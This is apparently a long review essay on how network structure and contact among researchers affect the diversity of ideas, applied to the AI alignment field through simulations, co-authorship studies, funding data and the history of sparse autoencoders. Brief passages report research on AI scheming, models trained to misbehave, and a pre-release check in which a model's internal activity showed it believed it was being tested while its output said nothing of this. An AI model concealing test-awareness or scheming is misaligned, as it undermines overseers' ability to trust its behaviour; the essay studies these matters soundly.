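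*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* adds other sources of delay, such as errors in passing solutions on, and argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by keeping solutions diverse for a while. If so, sparse contact is one option among several. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* questions whether such diversity determines how efficient a community is.

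Wu and O'Connor judge many of these mechanisms by whether they would be practical and ethical to use. In models, confirmation bias and distrust between groups preserve diversity, but nobody would recommend them. The three proposals they favour are for funders to coordinate who works on what, for companies to share their research, and for institutions to promote work by scholars whom others tend to ignore.

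Their case for making companies share results rests on a model by Wu in which a small group reads everyone's results but publishes none of its own. That group reaches the truth more often than the others because they see less evidence and spend longer testing methods that turn out to be worse, and the group learns from their results. In alignment, where companies do much of the research, secrecy could preserve a variety of approaches without benefiting outsiders.

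### Copying in simulated groups

Models of choosing between two methods leave out much of research, in which people mostly improve on existing solutions. Other studies model this as a search for the highest point in a landscape, where each location is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. Unlike a simple landscape with one peak, a rugged landscape has many, so people who accept only improvements can get stuck on a low one, where every small step leads down.

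In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching for solutions on a rugged landscape. Their agents copied the best solution they could see if it beat their own, and otherwise tried a small change. Agents linked only to their nearest neighbours ended up with better solutions than agents who could all see each other. Fully connected groups improved quickly at first, then converged on one peak and stopped improving.

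Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found the opposite with people in 2012. In the 256 web-based experiments described in *Collaborative learning in networks*, groups of 16 searched a two-dimensional map for the highest score. Mason and Watts compared eight networks, and groups did better in those where information could travel in fewer steps, even though the map had features that should have favoured slower networks. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) describes a networked search task given to AI agents.

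Mason and Watts's result is not evidence for adding links, because each participant had three neighbours in all eight networks, which gave every network 24 links and a density of 0.20. The faster networks had shorter paths between distant members because their links were arranged differently. Lazer and Friedman's two groups differed in both path length and density.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They simulated groups of 100 agents for 200 rounds, with each solution a string of 15 digits. In each round, an agent looked at three others' solutions and picked the highest-scoring one under the "best member" rule, or the most common one under the "conformity" rule. It copied that solution only if it scored higher than the agent's own, and otherwise tried changing a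 single digit.

Slow networks did better under the best-member rule, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, while fast networks did better under the conformity rule, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. Only one agent has a new solution at first, so conformist agents are slow to adopt it and keep exploring in the meantime. Fast links then do little harm and help better solutions spread. Best-member agents already rush to copy the leader, and fast links make this worse. Conformists also found better solutions than best-member agents in every rugged-landscape network that Barkoczi and Galesic tried.

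Barkoczi and Galesic got both results on Mason and Watts's type of landscape as well as their own, so a difference between the two tasks can't be the whole explanation. They do not know exactly how Mason and Watts's participants chose, but those participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three neighbours shared, which fits the conformity rule.

How much the network matters still depends on the problem's difficulty. On a landscape with one peak, all of Barkoczi and Galesic's groups reached the top, and those that copied their best member got there fastest. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (2008), Mason, Jones and Goldstone asked people to guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' scores. Hemmatian and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that dense groups do best on easy problems and sparser ones on rugged problems. Participants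 also tended to converge on one solution even when another was equally good.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) proposes another explanation for the conflict, based on what people do when they meet. In its simulation, agents have different skills and can work on a solution together instead of copying it. Sparse networks did better when agents mostly copied, and dense networks when agents mostly collaborated. A highly connected group could get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later.

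If these simulations are a guide, a dense alignment field would be safest when researchers wait for several groups to adopt an approach, or contribute their own expertise to it. It would be most at risk if they switch to whatever currently has the highest score. But the simulations leave out a weakness of the conformity rule, because their agents always know a solution's true score and never adopt a worse one. When nobody can measure success, three groups may share an approach because they all copied it from the same place.

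### Experiments on combining and gathering ideas

*Impact of network structure on collective learning*, a 2020 study by Brackbill and Centola, used a task closer to research. In 16 competitions, groups of data scientists looked for better statistical models. In every one, groups with slow networks did better than groups with fast ones on both their best solution and their average solution. Participants adopted a neighbour's solution only if it was better than their own, so the result fits Barkoczi and Galesic's explanation. It also shows that slow networks can do better with people as well as with simulated agents.

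Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd's *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups* (2016) reports an experiment with a problem that groups could not solve by improving a single idea. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students at the University of Montpellier worked in groups of six, mixing six ingredients to find a cure for a virus. The best treatments depended on two intermediate discoveries, A and B. In some groups, people could see everyone else's solutions, while in others they could see only their own subgroup's.

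Nobody in the fully connected groups found the most complex treatments, compared with 58% in the partly connected groups, according to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016). Everyone in a fully connected group had a reason to build on whichever of A and B came first.

The design favours partial connection because Derex and Boyd built a problem that requires two separate paths, and the sample was small, with 144 students in 24 groups. A network with no contact between subgroups would also have failed, since nobody could have combined A with B. The experiment is most relevant to alignment if a solution will need parts from quite different lines of work, such as a training method and a way to read a model's internal computations. If one line of work is enough, there is less reason to divide people among several.

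A network can also affect two parts of the same problem in opposite ways. In *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), groups of 16 gathered information and then worked out what it meant. Members of tightly clustered networks found more varied information but proposed less varied theories. Alignment researchers could apply this by pooling records of model behavior, such as cases of deception, while letting groups interpret them separately before comparing conclusions.

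### Time apart, then together

All these studies kept each network's structure fixed. *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) instead varied when people had contact. Participants in groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities, a task known as the travelling salesperson problem. Some saw their partners' solutions in every round, some only in certain rounds, and some never.

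People who worked alone found the best route more often than people in constant contact, but their average solution was worse. Groups with intermittent contact did well on both measures. Their solutions improved most in rounds when they saw each other's work after a period apart, presumably because they had found different solutions by then.

Bernstein and colleagues also let some participants save their best route and reload it later. Much like constant contact, this raised average performance and reduced exploration. People can get stuck on their own earlier success even without influence from others.

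The task suits this arrangement because anyone can measure two routes and see which is shorter. Alignment researchers who come back from a period apart may not be able to tell whose idea is better, though they could still use the method on questions with a good test. Results from groups of three are also weak evidence of how it would work in a field of hundreds. Almaatouq and others, cited by Hemmatian and colleagues, found a related result: networks that gradually become denser can beat any fixed network. Members of these growing networks explore separately at first and pool their findings later.

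### What a deadline changes

Most of the evidence for sparse networks comes from long simulations. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations on rugged landscapes, agents who copied the best member were ahead early but fell behind later, so a short enough deadline would reverse the paper's conclusion about whom to copy. Zollman likewise prefers the speed of connected groups to the reliability of sparse ones when time is short or when researchers' first guesses are probably close to the truth.

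In Weisberg's figures for ten researchers, a ring that finishes is right 97% of the time, compared with 89% for a complete network. As a rough estimate, when the complete network is sure to finish before the deadline, the ring is the better choice only if its own chance of finishing in time is above about 92% (0.89/0.97). For a hundred researchers, the figures from Rosenstock and colleagues raise that threshold to 99%. A deadline of 200 rounds would be ten times the complete network's average finishing time but only a tenth of the ring's.

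This assumes that a wrong answer is no worse than an unfinished debate. If researchers agree too early that no better safeguard exists, a company may release a system that it would have held back while they still disagreed. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, no agreement is worth 0 and a wrong answer is worth −5. For ten researchers, the complete network is then worth 0.89 − 5 × 0.11, or 0.34. A ring that finishes is worth 0.97 − 5 × 0.03, or 0.82, so the ring is the better choice if its chance of finishing in time is above about 41%. A deadline favors density only to the extent that the field can tolerate a wrong answer, or that the release will happen whether or not researchers agree.

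There are also ways to recover from a bad result faster than a ring does. The table below uses the same six researchers who saw, or didn't see, the result of 3 successes in 10, and again assumes that each later batch has 6 successes.

| Arrangement after the bad result | Researchers still testing | Further rounds until all six favour the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 0 | Never |
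| Ring | 3 | 3 |
| Complete network, with a funder paying one researcher to continue | 1 | 2 |
| Ring for one round, then full sharing | 3 | 1 |

If the deadline is two rounds away, the last two arrangements succeed and the ring does not, although five of its six members favour the new method by then. Paying one researcher to continue takes the least effort, but the group then depends on that person's luck, and a second bad batch would set everyone back. Full sharing after one round of working separately is fastest because three people have gathered evidence and everyone sees all of it at once.

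Timing the sharing this way requires some idea of when the deadline will fall. In 2025, Arb Research quoted company leaders whose dates for fully automated AI research were eight years apart. If the field waited until just before the later date to pool its findings, it could miss the earlier one, so regular exchanges are safer than a single one at the end.

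## How alignment researchers are connected

Extra contact would have less effect in a field whose researchers are already well connected. Alignment can look like a field where everyone already talks to everyone or one whose groups have never met, depending on who counts as an alignment researcher and what counts as contact.

### The field's size and agendas

About 620 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety at 68 organizations in September 2025, according to one person's detailed count, and about 490 more worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical questions. The same person had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022. If technical staff doubled in those three years, each researcher would have needed about twice as many contacts to keep the field's density the same.

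The counter looked for organizations, partly with an AI research tool, and then used their websites to estimate how many people worked on safety. Adding up those estimates by agenda gives this division:

| Agenda | Approximate staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (explaining a model's internal computations) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour) | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
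| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | 11 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of ideal agents) | 8 |
| Other named agendas | 41 |
| Miscellaneous technical work | 210 |

These figures are rough. The list assigns each organization a single agenda, so all 40 of Anthropic's listed staff count as interpretability researchers, although the company runs several safety teams. The list also includes one nonprofit, Apart Research, twice. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the list misses many university researchers whose groups don't call themselves AI safety organizations. *Reverse engineering*, an entry on the website of Arb Research's Shallow Review survey, estimates that 100 to 200 people work full time on reverse-engineering models, which is only one part of interpretability. Staff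 numbers had been growing by about 21% a year. At that rate, the 2025 total would have reached 750 by September 2026, not counting the AI agents that now do some alignment research.

Paper counts suggest a larger field. A search of preprints for phrases specific to AI safety found 427 in 2022 and 3,813 in 2025, a ninefold rise while staff only doubled. Many authors must work outside the listed organizations, publish more than before, or use safety terms for work they would once have described differently. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* used a much broader definition, which includes topics such as algorithmic fairness and data poisoning, and counted about 30,000 articles between 2017 and 2022, still only about 2% of all AI research.

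Kirchner, Smith and colleagues mapped an earlier stage of the field in *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022). They collected preprints and posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site, and found that output had grown from fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 to more than 400. They sorted the articles into five groups by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. The largest group, which they labelled alignment foundations, contained 988 of the 3,201 articles (31%). Its closest equivalent in the 2025 count, agent foundations, had about 1% of the staff.

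A gap this wide suggests that the field moved from theory towards experiments on real models, even though articles and staff are different measures and theorists wrote many short posts. The gap doesn't show that the field became more uniform, because interpretability, evaluations and control all grew while one old approach shrank. The grouping method can't show whether the field became more uniform either, because the analysts choose how many groups it produces.

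### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

The largest study of these researchers' connections, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examines links between AI safety and AI ethics, a field concerned with present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 keywords typical of safety, such as "loss of control" and "shutdown problem", and 102 typical of ethics. A language model then checked every paper containing at least one keyword, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

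Roytburg and Miller classified the 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, the 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the remaining 609 as mixed. They classified each author in the same way, using the combined scores of that author's papers. For the network, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together.

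Of all the links, 83.1% joined people on the same side, either safety or ethics. Among links involving safety researchers, 73.5% were with other safety researchers. Among links involving ethics researchers, 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the sides counts once in the total but lowers both groups' shares.

These numbers probably exaggerate the divide, because the classification uses the same papers that create the links. When two people write a safety paper together, it counts as a safety paper for both, which makes them look more alike regardless of their other work. An author needed only two papers to enter the network, so one shared paper could be half of each coauthor's record. Taken literally, the rule means that a pure safety author can't have written with a pure ethics author, since their joint paper would have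 changed the classification of at least one of them. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also destroys this built-in similarity, so the test can't correct for it.

Mixed authors made up 51% of the network, yet the three percentages are consistent only if every link joins safety to safety, ethics to ethics or safety to ethics. The calculation must therefore have omitted mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. If it omitted them, the 83.1% figure excludes the people most likely to connect the two fields.

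Bridging authors connect two otherwise separate communities through their co-authorships. To see how much the safety and ethics fields depend on them, Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, were on 88.1% of these chains, and the best-connected 1% were on 58.0%. In their summary, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors.

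Most of this concentration has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 5% of researchers were still on 86.4% of the chains between the two groups. A few prolific people connect the network as a whole, and connections between the two fields depend on them only slightly more than other connections do.

Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors. Removing the top 400, about 9% of the network, raised the share of links within one side from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share that crossed between sides fell by almost half. They call the connection between the fields extremely fragile, but another of their tests supports this less. Removing 200 authors cut the share of chains that included someone in the top 5% from 88.1% to 50.8%. In networks where each author kept the same number of links but had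 random partners, the same removals cut that share much further, from 77.0% to 18.3%.

Their comparison of distances suggests a smaller gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

The gap could still waste effort, because interpretability researchers and ethicists who study transparency both try to explain opaque models and may repeat each other's work. The gap would be hard to close because the two groups disagree about what matters. Some ethicists think that concern about future catastrophe takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms, while some engineers find ethicists' recommendations too vague to implement. But as long as they disagree, each side is likely to question assumptions the other takes for granted.

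### Company laboratories and universities

Social science doctoral students have mapped co-authorship within AI safety itself. They hand-picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, drawing on landmark papers and expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. This co-authorship network was much less divided. Chains of co-authors connected more than 95% of the authors, and institutions showed almost no preference for working with their own type, such as companies with other companies.

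Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were far from the most central institutions. Elite universities ranked highest on a measure that credits an institution for links to other well-connected institutions. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers, but they made up over 60% of the authors who most often connected others. The students concluded that the companies are insular and that universities and mobile researchers connect the field.

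Authors who have appeared under two employers may connect more people because they have written more papers, rather than because they moved. Someone with ten safety papers has had more chances than someone with one both to appear under two employers and to connect other people. Comparing authors with the same number of papers would separate the two explanations.

The choice of papers could also have produced the result about universities. One commenter pointed out that MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, had alone contributed to about 185 papers, and that similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Mentors in these programmes come from universities and companies, and fellows may list the university where they are enrolled as their affiliation, so fellowship work can look like university work. The students planned to repeat the analysis with a larger set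 of papers.

In a small set of papers, even one can noticeably change the co-authorship network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has more than 20 authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere. It alone creates over 200 co-author links, many of them between companies and universities, even if some of the people linked hardly spoke to each other.

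The two co-authorship studies are compatible because a field can have many internal links and few external ones. The students looked only at co-authorship within safety, while Roytburg and Miller looked at co-authorship between safety and another field. Neither study measured whether well-connected authors pursued fewer approaches, so neither can show that their connections made them more alike.

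### Contact outside joint papers

Much of the contact between alignment researchers never leads to a joint paper. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum, usually with one author and almost never with more than four, while some preprints had over 60. Part of the difference arose because the forum did not let all users add co-authors until 2019. A theorist who argues with colleagues on the forum every week would look nearly isolated on a map of co-authorship.

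Ideas can also pass from public posts into a company's work. In 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. A post on LessWrong, a related forum, then described an improvement called the R-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined that improvement with their own changes in a new version of Anthropic's tool and released the code. The new version recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier tool. Supporters of denser connectivity hope for this kind of reuse, which in this case required only that someone read a public post.

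Personal and financial ties are even harder to map. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025) describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who share offices, friends and sometimes homes with colleagues at other organizations. Many of their organizations, and training programmes such as MATS, depend on a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder.

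A shared funder can influence two teams that never talk to each other, much as the official code did in March's simulation. If applicants expect a donor to prefer certain topics, they may propose similar projects independently. Creating more separate teams would then add little variety unless they also had different funders.

Transformer criticizes this closeness for encouraging groupthink and letting a few ideas dominate. It quotes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language research of 50 years ago. Its authors take the risk of scheming seriously but worry that a tight-knit group of researchers who expect scheming will see it too readily. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods. If so, links inside the field haven't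 prevented the duplicated work that connectivity should reduce, because the earlier results came from outside the field.

The argument for insularity is that it saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compares to three years in other fields. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it easier to hire people he knows because he doesn't have to vet them. Both benefits come from close contact within a group and don't require excluding outsiders. The article relies mainly on interviews and examples, which show that the ties exist and that some insiders worry about them, but don't measure how much the ties narrow research.

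### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

If Nate Soares is right that alignment researchers do not "stack", more contact among them would bring little extra speed. Researchers stack if four times as many highly skilled people could finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Soares argued in 2023 that newcomers with a strong vision mostly start separate programmes. Adding John Wentworth, for example, did not speed up the research of Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano. Soares thought that support staff and a few like-minded colleagues might double a leader's speed. He had tried several times to get leaders to work in one direction and failed.

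He illustrated the problem with a deliberately crude model in which every programme succeeds after exactly 30 years, so a hundred programmes take as long as one. A commenter replied that the result changes if finishing times are random. If each of *n* independent programmes takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to succeed in any year, the first success comes after about 30/*n* years on average. Ten programmes would need about three years, the same speedup as dividing one job perfectly among ten people.

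Much therefore depends on whether a solution needs a minimum amount of time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose every programme needs at least 20 years, plus a random period that averages ten. One programme then takes 30 years on average, while the first of ten to finish takes 21. Adding more programmes can't reduce the time below 20 years. Only faster progress within a programme can do that, and useful links between researchers would matter most there.

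Other replies questioned whether every programme would eventually succeed. If most directions fail and nobody knows which, adding researchers raises the chance that someone is pursuing a good one. Newcomers can also learn from other people's failures without joining their programmes, so knowledge may accumulate even when leaders don't collaborate. One commenter partly blamed the forums, where inventing a new formalism is more fun and brings more approval than extending an old one. Academic reviewers, by contrast, usually make authors build on earlier work.

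Soares was describing leaders of conceptual research, and he considered the spread of directions healthy. If he is right about conceptual work, links between its researchers neither speed it up much nor make it uniform, because researchers rarely adopt each other's programmes. In interpretability, however, the improved lens shows that people can build on one another's methods, since they can run two tools and compare the results.

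### Has exploration fallen as the field has grown?

In a 2022 forum exchange about whether 10,000 people should work on alignment, one participant argued that growth reduces exploration because large groups push their members towards an elite consensus and become afraid of anything that could damage their reputation. The participant compared this to the pandemic, when health authorities around the world changed policy together and were reluctant to try unusual options, such as trials that deliberately infect volunteers with the virus. The participant also said that promising new agendas had become rarer over the previous five years and that established researchers were spending their time on newcomers.

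The other side answered that new groups and agendas were multiplying, and that 10,000 people could work in hundreds of separate organizations. If agendas did seem scarcer, there were other possible reasons: newcomers may defer to mentors, early members may have been unusually talented, or people who have become pessimistic may judge every new idea more harshly. Newcomers can also join existing agendas, which the founders could not do because there were none.

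The two sides were partly counting different things. The sceptic agreed that there were many new groups but thought nearly all their agendas were at least five years old. He or she counted a new version of an old idea as the same agenda. A dataset on the origins of research directions, completed in 2026, partly supports both observations. It records 24 new safety organizations in 2024, more than in any other year. Many were small specialists in interpretability, security or monitoring models' written reasoning, so an increase in organizations doesn't mean an equal increase in approaches. But the dataset also lists evaluations, AI control and "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to misbehave) as directions that appeared or took shape in the 2020s. The sceptic's claim looks less convincing now than it did in 2022, although the dataset's compiler decided what counted as a separate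 direction.

Another forum participant proposed keeping many small discussion spaces with loose links between them. They argued that a small research group may give up an odd idea if it has to keep up with the whole field's conversation, just as a population at the edge of a species' range may fail to adapt if it keeps mixing with the centre. People also hesitate to adopt ideas until their peers approve, which favours small contributions that everyone knows how to judge. The experiments with partly connected groups offer some support for the proposal. A commenter cautioned against adding spaces without a good reason and suggested a channel in an existing one.

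The proposal assumes that a group that makes a mistake mostly harms itself, and that everyone will recognize a good solution. Both assumptions are more likely to hold for a problem with a benchmark than for one where success is hard to define. A small group that wrongly concludes a model is safe could persuade a company to release it, and outsiders might have no quick way to show that the group was wrong.

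### Whether money and attention lead or follow

The 2026 dataset also helps to show whether funding creates new directions. It covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including $764 million in specific grants, and uses keyword searches of preprints to measure researchers' attention. It shows no consistent order:

- Attention came first in evaluations. ARC Evals was testing models for dangerous abilities in 2022, but the dataset has no specific grants for evaluations before 2024. It then has about $97 million, nearly all from 2024 and 2025.
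- Money came first in AI control. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and Redwood had a formal control agenda by 2023.
- Money for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and ran ahead of publications.
- Interpretability had only about $1 million in specific grants, yet 37 times as many papers as the field's average number of papers per dollar would predict.

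The comparison for interpretability is misleading because the grant total leaves out both a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, and AI companies' spending on their own teams. General grants to an organization may also fund interpretability without being labeled as such. In AI control, Open Philanthropy may have funded capable people who later came up with the idea, in which case the funding would have come first but not been intended for control research.

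Keyword searches also find ideas late, because researchers often work on an idea before it has a settled name. Recent years have more events partly because the compiler searched them more thoroughly. The compiler rightly treats explanations of why money or attention moved as interpretation, because dates alone can't show whether a funder influenced the field or made a good guess about where it was going.

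The dataset's clearest finding about diversity is that funding now comes from more kinds of sources. Until about 2020, nearly all the recorded grant money came from philanthropists, especially Open Philanthropy. Since 2023, governments have added large sums, including about $159 million for the UK AI Security Institute and related programmes. Teams with different funders have less reason to guess at one donor's preferences, though governments may all favour similar work, such as evaluations and security.

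### Sparse autoencoders

The history of one interpretability method shows how quickly researchers can adopt an approach and how hard it is to tell why they leave it. Individual neurons in AI models often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If that was right, researchers would have to separate the concepts before they could understand the network.

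A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network trained to do this. It converts a list of neuron activities, *x*, into a longer list of features, *f*, and then reconstructs *x* from *f*. In the basic version, training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ |*fᵢ*|,

where *x̂* is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once, with *λ* setting the balance between them. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent one recognizable concept.

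Anthropic drew wide attention to the method in October 2023 with results on a small one-layer model. By the following April, Anthropic (2024) was studying how to allocate computing power for larger autoencoders and planning to expand the team substantially. In July 2024, nine months after the first results, its rival Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that anyone could use.

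Eight months later, in March 2025, Google DeepMind also published evidence against the tools it had released. In *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, Nanda, Conmy and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders had done poorly on practical tasks and that their team was giving them lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, described the team's broader shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on safety.

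These dates show when results became public, not how fast they changed other people's work. The number of preprints on mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers models' internal computations, rose from 257 in 2024 to 657 in 2025, so the negative results didn't stop growth in the wider area. But the count also includes work on other methods, some of the papers may be criticisms, and some projects that appeared in 2025 may have begun before March. Measuring how fast the negative results spread would require counting how many teams started new projects with sparse autoencoders before and after those results came out.

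The same figures are evidence against the idea that interpretability was taking over the field. The number of interpretability preprints equalled about 20% of the number of safety preprints in 2021, 12% in 2024 and 17% in 2025, though the two counts come from separate searches. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The small grant total gives little support to his claim about grantmakers, but Anthropic's leaders could have influenced the field through hiring, publications and prestige.

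Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed direction as well. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved from trying to understand networks fully to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present one of the team's newer tools. They trained one model to describe another's internal activity in ordinary language, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. In a pre-release check of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

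Both companies turned to practical interpretability within about a year of each other, and their teams had been in contact. Lindsey had co-written the paper on open problems with Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. Neither the timing nor the contact shows that one team copied the other. Lindsey gives two reasons that would apply even if the teams had never met: new models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate real cases of misbehaviour. Evidence of imitation would have to come from the Anthropic team's discussions, or from a comparison with similar laboratories that had no contact with Google DeepMind.

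In October 2026, Cammarata raised a more fundamental challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which an image model seemed to spread the concept of a car across several neurons for dogs. He now thinks this was ordinary generalization. The pair published no other example, and Cammarata never saw one and knows of nobody else who has published one. When he changed the model's architecture without making it larger or giving it new data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90% of the patterns he examined in Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, have one main function.

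If Cammarata is right, a line of research grew from an interpretation that went largely unchallenged for six years. That would resemble early agreement in Zollman's model, except that the cause would be a shared interpretation of the evidence, which more data of the same kind might not have corrected. Many people who adopted sparse autoencoders had read the same few papers, so their agreement added little independent support. But Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on how weak a response he counts. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* also describes the work as controversial. Qwen3-32B is an open model, so researchers who still favour sparse autoencoders can repeat his audit with their own definition of a single job.

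## AI assistance and the range of scientific ideas

Researchers who have never communicated can come to think alike because they read the same papers or ask the same AI model what to work on next. If two of them describe similar interests, the model may give both the same suggestion, and each may assume no one else has the idea. Shared-model correlation is the similarity between researchers' ideas that comes from using the same AI model.

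This weakens the case for sparse networks. In Zollman's simulations, a ring did better than a complete network because some of its members hadn't seen a discouraging result, so they kept testing the new method. But the simulated researchers started with separate, random beliefs. If they had all first asked one model which method to try, and it had recommended the old one, nobody would have tested the new method in either network. Keeping groups apart protects variety only if the groups get their ideas from different sources.

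### The same suggestion for different people

Researchers who use the same model can get similar ideas, even in a small group. In a pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 24 researchers, eight each from efficient AI, medical AI and video understanding. They gave Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, each person's biography and publication titles, and asked it to propose one future project per person. Two pairs of researchers got near-duplicate projects, all about measuring uncertainty in the analysis of clinical images.

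Two duplicates among so few users could mean many more in a larger group, because possible pairs multiply much faster than users. Eight people form 28 pairs, so the three areas had 84 pairs of close colleagues, two of which matched. A hundred researchers in one area would form 4,950 pairs, and about 118 would match at the same rate, though this is a rough extrapolation from two cases. The pilot also had no comparison with unaided researchers, and two specialists in medical imaging might have picked such a popular topic without help.

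A model can give each user an original idea and still make its users converge, because an idea can be new to the field and still be the same one other users get. Suppose a model suggests 20 projects equally often, and nobody has tried any of them. Everyone who asks early on is likely to get a new idea. But if a hundred people ask, they will get only about 20 different projects, with an average of five people on each. Without the model, the same people might have had worse ideas but come up with 50 different ones.

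Overlap increases if the model suggests one project more often than the others. With 20 equally likely projects, two users get the same one 5% of the time. If one project comes up half the time and the other 19 split the rest equally, they get the same one 26% of the time. The field could still benefit if the 20 projects were much better than the 50, or if five teams on each project checked one another's work, though they would be poor at catching mistakes that came from the model itself.

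Experiments on creative work have also found that AI can help individuals while making their collective output less varied. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, in which access to AI raised the creativity ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people who created things with AI and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity.

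The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports the effect as *d* = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores were normally distributed, work made with AI would score as more alike than work made without it in about 59% of random comparisons, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

The average effect for creative work may not apply to research. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) reports that the effect was stronger when the task restricted which answers made sense than when it was open-ended. Adhikari considers research ideas a restricted task, which would make the effect larger than average, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

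Adhikari also describes a study in which Moon, Green and Kushlev compared AI-written essays with human ones. Each AI-written essay added fewer new ideas to the collection than each human one, and the gap widened as the collection grew. This is what would happen if a model kept drawing on a limited stock of ideas, as in the example with 20 projects.

Evidence from everyday use is less consistent. Adhikari reports that Qiu and others found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of some new GPT models, but increases in other periods. Qiu's group was testing for a feedback loop in which people repeat what models tell them and later models learn from what people write.

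### How widely AI agents explore

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) compares research proposals that AI agents wrote on their own with published papers. It covers 155 research areas in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. For each proposal, an agent received five related papers published between 2020 and 2025 and wrote a research question and a method. Tang and Yang tried five agent designs, four of which could also search for other papers available at the time. They asked for novelty in every design, and in one they demanded ideas "unlike anything seen before". The agents produced 219,655 usable proposals.

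The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four open-weight language models with 8 to 35 billion parameters: Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, Hermes-4-14B and Qwen3-35B.

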